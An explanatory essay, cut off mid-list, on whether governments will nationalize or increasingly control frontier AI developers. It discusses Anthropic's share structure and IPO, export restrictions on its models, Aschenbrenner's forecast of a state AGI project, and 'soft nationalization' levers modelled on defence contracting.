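# Whether Governments Would Leave Advanced AI in Private Hands or Take It Over, and What That Means for Regulation

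## What it means to own or control advanced AI

A small number of private companies, most of them American, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. These companies are usually called frontier developers. Within the law, they decide for themselves what to train, whom to sell it to and when to release it. Many of the people who work on these systems expect them to become transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough, if widely used, to profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security. Governments rarely leave technology with such effects wholly to its owners, but they don't always own it themselves. States own their nuclear weapons, for example, while private firms build their fighter aircraft, and it is not obvious which of the two AI will come to resemble. People usually discuss this question as one of nationalization,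 the transfer of a private company or its assets into state ownership, although most of what a government might do stops well short of that.

In 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, claimed that its model Mythos outperforms humans at some cybersecurity and cyberattack tasks. It released Mythos only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. By early June, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, there were reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Someone has to decide whether the agency may do that, who else may have the model, and what they may use it for. That could be the government, the cloud company whose machines run the model, or Anthropic, which had already fallen out with the Pentagon over the military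 uses it would allow. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (June 2026), the United States can now stop a frontier model from spreading and has shown that it is willing to, but has not settled who should make that decision or on what evidence.

### Shares and decisions

Owning a company usually means having a claim on its profits and a say in its decisions. A state worried about security cares about controlling the decisions. Control rights are the power to decide which models a company trains, who may use them and for what, and when they are released, regardless of who owns the company. The most contested control right is release authority, the right to permit, delay or forbid a model's release.

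Shares and control rights can exist apart, and Anthropic is a good example of both halves. Amazon holds close to 11% of the company and Google's parent, Alphabet, nearly 10%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reported. At the price of Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, Amazon's holding was worth about $159 billion. It consists of non-voting stock. In June, meanwhile, the US Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer in order to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic put the models back, as it recounted in the prospectus described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. So a government that did not own the company took two models off the market, which $159 billion of shares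 gave Amazon no right to do. (Amazon was not powerless. Public reporting suggests that its cloud division alerted officials to a possible way round the safeguards on Fable 5. But that influence came from its position as a cloud provider, and Amazon would have had it without a single share.)

Some reformers want to separate ownership from control. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes two proposals. Under one, the public would hold non-voting shares, which would pass AI profits to citizens but leave every decision with the company. Under the other, a government would hold "golden shares", which would give it a veto when public safety is at stake. Asking whether "the state should own AI" conflates these proposals, which have almost nothing in common except that both involve shares.

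### The developers at the end of 2026

Anthropic went public in November, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the company announcement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record, and a private placement added $26 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar claims, and about $1.1 trillion without them. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

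Anthropic's buyers got shares in a company with an unusual structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes its five classes of share. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry profits and one vote each. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters but no profits. The founders' economic stake is far smaller. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has about 1.3%, and the other six each hold nearly the same number of shares. Strategic partners hold Class N shares, which carry profits but no ordinary vote, and employees are to get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no profits.

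The remaining class, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to work through the directors it appoints. A government that bought every Class A share on the market would have 49.9% of the general vote but no say over most of the board. To take control under the company's own rules, it would need two particular shares, neither of which is sold on an exchange. Even if the trust's stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

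Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the board of the company that makes ChatGPT. That operating company is also a public benefit corporation, and investors and employees hold most of its shares. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, in a round to which Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, as Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026) reported. In November they valued it at $1.25 trillion, less than the company had hoped for. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) names SoftBank and MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, among the investors in that round.

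Elon Musk's xAI merged with SpaceX, which listed in June. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk, whereas Anthropic's spread it among seven people. Humain, a Saudi AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI in February and became a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). State-backed Gulf money is already invested in two American frontier developers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group are divisions of listed companies and have no share price of their own. In China, DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion funding round in October.

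### What a takeover would have to secure

If a government decided to take over one of these companies anyway, the shares would be the least important thing to acquire. A frontier developer consists of its model weights, compute, staff, know-how and customers, and a state could take control of some of these more easily than others.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough hardware. This is why Anthropic warned investors that states and its own insiders could steal its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A government with a court order would get the same files as a thief, and the weights are the easiest of a developer's assets to seize.

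Compute, the chips and data centres on which models are trained and run, is harder to seize than it looks because much of it belongs to companies other than the AI developers, even though a data centre cannot move. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for its computing infrastructure, and on chips made in Taiwan. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion with such partners. A government that took over Anthropic would acquire those contracts and have to pay for them. To get the machines themselves, it would also have to command some of the largest companies in the world.

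Whoever owns an AI company, its staff can resign and take some of its know-how with them. Anthropic exists because a group of researchers left OpenAI and started again, and about six years later investors valued the new company more highly than the old one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists "algorithmic secrets" beside model weights as something developers must protect. A state could seize the secrets that exist as code and documents, but not an engineer's sense of why the last training run went wrong. Researchers could leave one nationalized company for a competitor, but leaving would be harder if the state had absorbed all the competitors too, because researchers would then have to go abroad or leave the field.

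Customers can leave even more easily. As of September, 11,900 customers were paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and government agencies account for under 1% of its revenue. Even a large customer can switch quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the two fell out earlier in the year. If commercial customers did the same after a government takeover, taxpayers would have to pay for the compute.

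A takeover would be much more likely to secure a developer's current model than its capacity to build the next one. That might be enough for a government facing an emergency, but it would not be enough for one that wants to stay ahead of a rival for ten years, unless models come to do most of the work of designing their successors. Anthropic already relies on its own models to help make new ones. As this reliance grows, more of a developer's value will lie in weights and chips and less in people, who can quit. That would make a takeover easier and more tempting.

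### The scale of state involvement

A government that seizes an AI developer outright risks losing much of what makes the developer valuable, so governments have reason to consider lesser measures first. These measures are listed below, roughly from lightest to heaviest.

1. Reporting: the developer must tell the government what it is training, what risks it has found and what it is doing about them.
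2. Testing: officials, or evaluators they trust, examine a model for dangerous capabilities, usually before release.
3. Licensing: the developer needs the government's permission to train or release a model, so that release authority passes to the state.
4. Priority orders: the government makes a company serve its orders ahead of other customers', as the US Defense Production Act of 1950 allows.
5. Embedded officials: government staff work inside the company, see what employees see, and may have to approve certain decisions.
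6. Public stakes: the state or a public fund holds shares in the company, with or without votes.
7. A single state-backed project: the government merges or replaces a country's competing developers with one effort under its direction, a centralised project, which may still leave private shareholders in place.
8. Full state ownership: the state owns the company and its assets, and appoints the people who run it.

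The order is rough because the list mixes control with ownership. A 2% non-voting stake comes later in the list than a licensing law but takes less control away from the company. Some real measures also fall between two steps. California's SB 53 requires developers to report how they mitigate catastrophic risks but gives nobody the power to halt a release, as Just Security notes. On 30 November, Amodei proposed going much further by letting the government block unsafe models and placing independent evaluators, rather than government officials, inside companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

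On paper, the US federal government has little control over advanced AI. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to give the government access to a model before release. In practice, the government had authority over the release of two Anthropic models for part of that month. The Cairo Review predicts that this gap will close in stages: first more visibility into developers' work, then conditions on training and release, then the integration of developers into defence work. It predicts formal nationalization only if these steps fail or a crisis intervenes. It describes China's approach as "state steering". Beijing can already direct private developers through registration rules, procurement, the allocation of compute and party channels, so it has less need to own them.

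### Four views

These are all forecasts of what governments will do. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, separate their forecast from their recommendation. They expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and see no credible way for the current light-touch approach to last. But they also think a race led by the US government would carry a high risk of war, authoritarian lock-in and loss of control of the AI itself, and they would prefer an internationally agreed halt. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, predicts that most democracies will not seize AI companies and recommends that they take small, passive stakes. Other writers focus mainly on what governments should do. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon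 of mass destruction and wants it out of private hands, while Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues the opposite.

Most positions in the debate are versions of four views. Two are mainly predictions and two are mainly judgements, so a person can hold more than one without contradiction.

- The state takes over: once AI bears heavily enough on national security, governments will absorb the developers into a centralised project or own them outright.
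- The state controls without owning: governments will leave the shares where they are and add one control after another until they hold the decisions that matter, a process known as soft nationalization.
- Private firms build under public rules: companies should keep their owners and run their own affairs, within laws that bind every developer alike.
- The public owns: citizens should hold some or all of the shares, through the state or a public fund, so that the profits, and on some versions the votes, belong to them.

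## The view that the state will take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this view in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at any intellectual task. His 165-page essay relies on "lots of speculation and projection", according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), but it is unusually specific about what the US government will do and when, so we can check its forecast. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* predicts that the government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and argues that no startup can handle what is coming.

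### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner doesn't number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, will decide military power. A lead of a few months could win a war, and by the early 2030s the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete.
2. States do not leave decisive weapons in the hands of private firms.
3. Companies cannot protect their model weights from a hostile state that makes stealing them a priority. Only a government can provide the vetting, monitoring and physical protection this would take.
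4. A crisis will make all of this plain to officials. A model might help novices make bioweapons or hack critical systems by itself, or Chinese spies might turn up inside the leading companies.
5. So the government will lead a national project to build superintelligence.

He expects a crisis to push governments into acting, so he isn't troubled by how little they were doing in 2024. He compares AI to Covid. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee, and Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. On this account, governments do little at first and then act suddenly on a large scale, so their inaction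 now is almost no evidence for or against the forecast.

*Situational Awareness* predicts that the mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. In its forecast, a government project is underway at some point between late 2026 and 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure location and Congress paying trillions of dollars for chips and power. By 2028 or 2029, AI systems are doing AI research so quickly that a decade's progress takes a year, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

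He expects a centralised project that stops short of full state ownership, though he says it "might" be literal nationalization. He thinks it more likely that AI developers would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the developers. The developers would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), so their shareholders might keep their shares and lose only the control rights.

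### Would it be a good thing?

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, but he also thinks a government project would be better than the alternative. His main reason is the chain of command. If superintelligence is as powerful as he expects, a chief executive who controlled it could plausibly overthrow the government, and he would rather rely on courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. Those institutions have lasted for centuries, he argues, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested. (He presumably means OpenAI, where Sam Altman returned within days of the board dismissing him in November 2023.) He also expects competition to make companies rush, and ordinary regulation to be too slow, though he isn't confident that a government would be competent. The forecast could be right even if these arguments are wrong,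 since governments often do things that are bad ideas.

Seth Herd, who writes about keeping advanced AI under human control, makes a similar forecast but doesn't know whether to welcome it. He argues that governments will probably pursue AGI and will want to stop others from getting it. They don't need to build it themselves, he points out in *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, because they still have a monopoly on force. Control could begin with two officials visiting each company and asking, politely and off the record, to be kept up to date. The companies would have good reason to agree, because existing laws on military technology are broad enough that fighting in court would look foolish.

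Herd sees advantages in government control. If fewer groups build AGI, there are fewer chances that one of them loses control of it or uses it maliciously. Governments are typically more patient than companies, and the United States and China might agree to limit the spread of AGI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But government control could also put enormous power into the hands of a few dangerous people. It could replace a race between companies with a more hostile race between states that distrust each other and have sometimes fought. Herd concludes that people should work out whether faster government involvement would help before they campaign for it.

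Aschenbrenner doesn't resolve the problem that no separate, stronger body could check a government's own AGI project. A state can check a powerful company because it is separate from the company and stronger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is the least likely kind of AGI developer to end up ruling the world, since its government can watch it and, if necessary, take it over by force.

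### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended something that sounded very similar. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else.

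The proposal was milder than its name suggests, and would have left the companies in private hands. The Commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for ordering goods, so that suppliers would serve the project ahead of other customers. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had worked the same way. He was partly right about the history. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium works at Hanford under contract, but the government owned the plant and the bombs.

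Congress does not appear to have taken up the recommendation. In February 2025, according to Axios, it was busy with the budget, and the commissioners were still circulating their report. The executive branch later borrowed the language. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). But Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* describes the mission as an Energy Department platform for using AI in scientific research, which is far from a merger of the leading developers.

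The closest Congress has come to a government AGI project is creating a Pentagon committee to study the technology. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described a provision of the annual defence bill, enacted that December, that required senior Pentagon leaders to study the military implications of AGI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, the committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. In August, a law firm's tracker of federal AI bills, Steptoe (2026), listed only one enacted law, which concerned deepfakes. This is weak evidence that Congress has gone no further, because the tracker is selective and leaves out the Pentagon committee, but it would be unlikely to omit an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the atomic bomb programme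 also began with a committee, so this one could still lead to a larger project.

### Weapons that private firms build

Nobody has built superintelligence, so it is hard to know whether it would determine military power. The forecast depends more on whether officials come to believe that it would. If they do, the next question is whether they would take the technology away from its owners.

The history of defence procurement suggests that governments might not take ownership of advanced AI. When the United States buys a fighter aircraft from Lockheed Martin, it specifies what it wants, pays for it and decides which foreign governments may have it, but the company's shareholders keep their shares. Aschenbrenner's own examples fit this pattern. He notes that Boeing's B-29 bomber cost more than the Manhattan Project, and that Boeing, which was a private company throughout, went on to use what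 it learned from building bombers in its 707 airliner. A state has a strong reason to control a strategically important technology, but ownership is an expensive way to do so and not the only one.

States don't always succeed even in controlling one. By Herd's account, governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and the spread of missile technology moderately, but tried to control cryptography and failed. Cryptography is the worrying precedent, since model weights are also just files. (Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute, however, and a state can find a data centre much more easily than it can find a programmer.)

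Aschenbrenner makes a better argument in a footnote than the general claim about decisive weapons. Private companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. A frontier developer, by contrast, has the finished model as soon as training ends and can use it immediately. If a model really were comparable to a nuclear weapon, leaving it on the developer's servers would be more like letting Lockheed Martin keep the jets it builds and run its own air force. I expect this would worry officials far more than who owns the developer's shares.

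Still, a government could control who possesses advanced AI by guarding the weights and deciding who may use them, without merging any companies. Aschenbrenner himself follows the nuclear rule only partly. He calls his proposal "unprecedentedly privatized" for a technology in the same class as weapons of mass destruction.

### Bombs and electricity

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, thinks the nuclear comparison is a bad one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, an analogy Huang called "stupid", Tom's Hardware reported. Huang said that a billion people have Nvidia's chips and that he recommends them to his family, but that he doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. On another occasion, he described AI as infrastructure that every country needs (Zuhair, *“No One Needs Atomic Bombs,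 Everyone Needs AI,” Says NVIDIA CEO*).

Huang sells the chips and was arguing about exports, but his objection also applies to who should own AI companies. A government could keep atomic bombs to itself because no one else had a use for them. A model that can find weaknesses in a foreign network can also find them in a hospital's software so that the hospital can fix them. Because the same weights do both jobs, the state cannot take over the military use of a model without also taking over its civilian uses.

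(Huang has also questioned government ownership directly. In Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (2026) he said he wasn't sure what its supporters wanted to achieve, since Americans already benefit from AI companies through share prices, taxes and jobs. That answers people who want to spread the profits. It doesn't answer Aschenbrenner, who is worried about who commands the models.)

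*Situational Awareness* anticipates the point about civilian uses. Aschenbrenner writes that nuclear technology also had peaceful uses, and that private companies built power stations while the government kept the weapons. He expects AI to follow the same order, with national security first and a flourishing private market once the danger has passed.

Unlike nuclear fission in 1942, advanced AI already has a commercial market. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government its nuclear monopoly before there was an industry to take over. An AI project that put civilian uses on hold would have to replace the money that commercial customers now pay frontier developers. Congress might well agree to this in wartime, but it would be a far harder decision than the one Roosevelt faced.

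The usual alternative is to compare AI to electricity, and AI does look more like electricity than like a bomb in how people use it. That doesn't show that AI will stay private. Britain and France both nationalized their electricity industries after the Second World War, and neither did so because it thought electricity was a weapon. But the comparison does weaken the argument that the state must take over all of AI because it is dangerous. A few capabilities, such as help with bioweapons, resemble a bomb, and governments will want to restrict those, but they can do so while leaving most of the business alone.

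### Spies and crises

Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone is enough to require a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by researchers who spent a year studying how such a project might work, expresses similar alarm about security. It claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. It also warns that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

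If the claim about spies is true, it gives the government a strong reason to help protect the developers but a much weaker reason to merge them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. They also suggest that a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks. They admit that they aren't security experts, but the Manhattan Project was a single project, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

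Aschenbrenner is right that fear in a crisis can make governments move very quickly. But during Covid, the US government spent trillions and still got its vaccines by paying private companies to develop them and ordering doses in advance. It did not take over Moderna. The alarm over Anthropic's models in 2026 had a similar result on a smaller scale. In the Associated Press' description, the administration went from a light touch to a heavier hand, and it did so using export controls. A worse crisis might produce a merger, though one could say that after any crisis. The evidence so far supports the claim that alarm leads governments to intervene much more than it supports the claim that they intervene by creating one national project.

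Herd's point about the monopoly on force is also a reason to doubt an early takeover. If the government can step in whenever it likes, it can wait and avoid the cost of running an AI company. But waiting works only if officials have time to react, and Aschenbrenner expects AI to improve too fast for that. If progress is slower, his forecast is much less likely, even if everything he says about military power is right.

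### Is a single project inevitable?

People who believe that a single project is inevitable often conclude that they should push early for a good version of it. Hadshar and Davidson accept that this would follow if centralisation were inevitable, but in an appendix they argue that it isn't and respond to the main arguments that it is.

One reason is economies of scale. As training gets more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, and eventually perhaps only one. Hadshar and Davidson reply that this depends on revenue as well as cost. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue evenly and both profit, and the same is true of *n* developers if revenue exceeds *n* times the cost. Rising costs alone therefore don't lead to a monopoly. Competition may also produce enough innovation to make up for the duplicated effort, and antitrust law discourages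 monopolies.

Another reason to expect a takeover is that the leading developer might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Once AI systems do AI research, a small lead could compound until one project had what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Hadshar and Davidson take this risk seriously but think governments could prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models. Governments could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. I find this the least convincing of their replies, because it shows that governments could stop one developer from getting too far ahead, but not that any of them will do so in time.

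The remaining reason, from Aschenbrenner, is that national security will bring the government in. Hadshar and Davidson agree that the government will very likely want to be heavily involved, but it can do this through defence contracts and public-private partnerships while several developers still compete. This seems right to me. The main weakness in Aschenbrenner's case is that his premises, if true, support a powerful government role but not a single project, unless there is some further reason why control over several companies would fail. Hadshar and Davidson still consider a single project possible, and they note that they aren't close to the US government.

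### What would count by the end of 2028

Aschenbrenner writes that the government will be "at the helm" in some way or other. Read loosely enough, almost any heavy regulation would prove him right. His description of the project is much more specific, however, and it gives us a reasonable test. The forecast is right if, by 31 December 2028, all of the following are true in the United States:

- Most of the leading developers have merged their frontier work into one programme, whether through a joint venture, contracts or state ownership.
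- Government officials have the final say over what the programme trains and who may use the results.
- The core researchers work under government security, at sites the government protects.
- Public money pays for a large part of the compute.

The forecast is wrong if the leading developers are still competitors that choose their own training runs, even if they need a licence to release a model and earn billions from the Pentagon. That outcome would support the view that states control without owning. A government laboratory that built its own models alongside the private ones would also count against the forecast, which is that the developers will join the project. If the government absorbed one developer and left the others alone, the forecast would be partly right. A secret project would make the forecast harder to judge, but hundreds of missing researchers and a trillion-dollar data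 centre would be hard to hide.

If AI progress stalls before 2028, the dates will be wrong, but we won't have learned much about what governments do when superintelligence is close. If progress stays fast and the companies remain separate, that will be serious evidence against the argument itself.

Two years before the deadline, his predictions have a mixed record. Washington became more worried about AI in 2026, roughly when he said it would. He also expected $10 trillion companies at about this stage, but in June Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, was worth roughly half that, according to the Associated Press. The developers have not merged, and one of them has just sold $81 billion of shares to investors who presumably expect it to keep operating as a business.

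## The view that the state will control without owning

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, broadly agree with Aschenbrenner about national security but reject his conclusion that the developers will merge. In *Soft Nationalization*, published a few months after his essay in 2024, they expect the US government to keep adding controls and to take over ownership only as a last resort. They say they aren't recommending any of the controls they describe.

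### Why not simply take the companies?

Cheng and Katzke think full nationalization is unlikely for political, practical and legal reasons. American policymakers tend to credit private competition for their country's lead in AI, and since the 1980s they have mostly moved work from the state to private firms. To take over the AI industry, they would have to abandon that belief in the industry where a mistake would matter most.

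The industry is also very large. Cheng and Katzke write that it had attracted more than $1 trillion of private funding and employed tens of thousands of people by 2024. Google, Microsoft and Meta had built their long-term plans around their AI groups, so a government could not remove one of those groups without damaging the rest of the company. Shareholders would go to court to stop any attempt. Nvidia, which then supplied about 80% of AI chips, was worth $3 trillion, and Cheng and Katzke struggle to imagine a legal and affordable way for the government to buy it.

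These arguments are mostly about cost, but if officials believed that superintelligence was a year away and would decide the next war, they would probably find the money, and Congress could change the law. A stronger argument from Cheng and Katzke is that the government wouldn't need to own the companies. It can get the particular things it wants, such as secure weights, military access and no sales to China, without buying a share.

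They also expect officials to become alarmed over several years, trying lighter measures first and heavier ones only if those fail. They therefore consider full nationalization possible, but only after much soft nationalization has failed.

### The levers

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy levers in four groups. Each set ranges from the kind of control that banks and power stations already face to something close to a takeover.

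| Group | What the levers govern | A mild example | A severe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight, appointments, joint projects | Regular reports on key metrics and incidents | Moving a developer's main teams into a federal agency |
| Operations | Training, customers, uses, compute | Notice of large training runs | A government agency as the only distributor of advanced models |
| Security | Staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity, containment | Required cybersecurity practices | Government allocation of researchers to jobs, which would amount to conscription |
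| Finance | Shares, profits, tax | A minority stake | A complete buyout |

Most of the ways a government could control an AI company without owning it have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and in 2008 the government replaced the leadership of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Officials could copy existing arrangements like these, which is quicker than inventing new ones.

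This list covers almost everything from ordinary regulation, which most industries already have, to traditional nationalization. Cheng and Katzke have accepted that "soft nationalization" is a poor name for the mild levers. Kalash broadens the idea further by counting subsidies, procurement and export controls, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. With a definition that broad, the forecast is almost certain to come true, but we learn very little from it. A more useful forecast is that the government will end up with most of the control rights, including release authority, while private investors keep the shares.

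### An arms race in 2029

No single lever would transfer that much control, so the forecast depends on how levers combine. Cheng and Katzke illustrate this with three invented scenarios. In the middle one, it is late 2029 and US intelligence agencies learn that China can field swarms of drones that fight without human direction. China has tied its AI companies closely to its defence industry, whereas the United States has mostly funded exploratory research. The news leaks, the public panics, and officials fear for Taiwan. The government then uses a different lever for each of its concerns:

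1. The armed forces lack the AI they need. The government expands its development partnerships with the companies and requires them to devote substantial resources to military work.
2. A spy could be working on those projects. Key researchers and engineers must now hold security clearances.
3. Rivals could learn from published research or from foreign collaborators. Export controls on research limit what the companies may share outside allied countries.
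4. Executives might still put commercial products first. The government places its own representatives on the companies' boards to see that defence work gets priority.
5. Smugglers are getting advanced chips to China despite the existing export controls. Anyone who wants to own or use the newest chips now needs a permit.

Under these measures, shareholders keep their shares, and the companies keep their civilian products and profits. But the government directs part of each company's research, vets the people who do it, votes on the board and decides who may have chips. The compulsory military work and the board seats matter most because they let the government tell a company to build something it would not otherwise build, while the other measures only let the government forbid things.

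The levers also create problems that call for more levers. Clearances reduce the number of people who can work on the military projects just when the government wants more people on them. In Cheng and Katzke's mildest scenario, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers by offering salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government responds by restricting where key researchers may travel and work, and then posts liaison officers inside the companies to identify them.

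Their third scenario does end in a full takeover. In 2035 a biotech startup builds an AI system for vaccine research that can also design viruses to target particular ethnic groups, and the government buys the company, hires its staff and bans similar work elsewhere. Here they expect ownership in a case where the company is small enough to buy and the government mainly wants to stop its research. Neither would be true of a frontier developer whose models the government wanted to use.

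### AI companies as defence contractors

The Cairo Review expects state control of AI in the United States to resemble the defence industry, in which private companies build weapons under heavy government control. That control has several parts, and each makes the next easier to impose.

The US government accounts for roughly three-quarters of Lockheed Martin's sales, and foreign governments for most of the rest, so the company can hardly refuse what its main customer asks. To work on anything secret, a contractor needs security clearances for its premises, its senior managers and the staff involved. Pentagon officials work inside the larger plants, where they check quality and accept finished goods. Contractors need an export licence to sell weapons abroad, or even to show the technical drawings to a foreign engineer in an American office. A contractor with foreign owners must also insulate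 its secret work from them. The American arm of Britain's BAE Systems, for example, operates under a security agreement that limits what its parent company can see and decide.

Parts of this already fit AI companies. American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon use frontier models, and The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, whereas officials usually go to the contractor. State-backed Gulf investors hold shares in OpenAI and xAI, so the rules on foreign ownership could apply to both companies.

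The comparison fails because AI companies depend little on government money. Government agencies supply less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, lost the Pentagon's business, and later in the year completed the largest stock-market debut on record. A shipyard that lost the navy's business would not have done so well. Since the government can't rely on its spending to control AI companies, it has to rely on orders and prohibitions, which companies can challenge in court.

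Export rules decide particular foreign sales for Lockheed, but for an AI company they can give the government control over whether a model is released at all. Officials can consider a fighter aircraft's few dozen possible foreign buyers one by one, while a chatbot has millions of users. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June, Anthropic turned them off for Americans too.

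Security clearances would also be awkward, since many leading AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get them. A company could set up a separate cleared team. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) expects something similar, with a classified line of AI splitting permanently from the commercial one and being developed on different data and under different rules. But the more separate that line became, the less control the government would have over the commercial models everyone else uses.

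An AI developer also keeps the finished model on its own servers, so a government that uses it has only access, on terms the company can change. Grogan argues that the state should therefore hold the weights itself, and that models whose developers publish the weights are ideal for this, since no vendor can withdraw them. That would prevent another dispute over permitted uses but, like a seizure, it would secure only the current model and not the next one. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares AI companies to defence contractors, but he does so in defence of private ownership.)

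### How control would grow

Cheng and Katzke do not say in what order the levers will come, but the Cairo Review lays out three stages. In the first, visibility, developers report to the government on their models, computing clusters and incidents, and submit to evaluations and security requirements. In the second, conditional permission, officials get access to large training runs, hold back some releases, restrict the release of weights and limit risky capabilities to customers whose identity the developer has checked. In the third, operational integration, companies develop some models in secret for the government and run them in secure facilities. The government directs part of the companies' computing capacity and gives the companies priority for chips and electricity.

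Four kinds of event could push Washington towards the third stage or beyond it:

- A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold. It might find unknown flaws in software, make biological engineering much easier or carry out long research projects alone. The pressure is greater if the developer itself admits that a general release would be unsafe, as Anthropic in effect did with Mythos.
- The government loses visibility. It learns too late about a major training run or a jump in capability, or it can't evaluate one independently.
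- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting or early warning, and so demand guaranteed access and the power to override the company.
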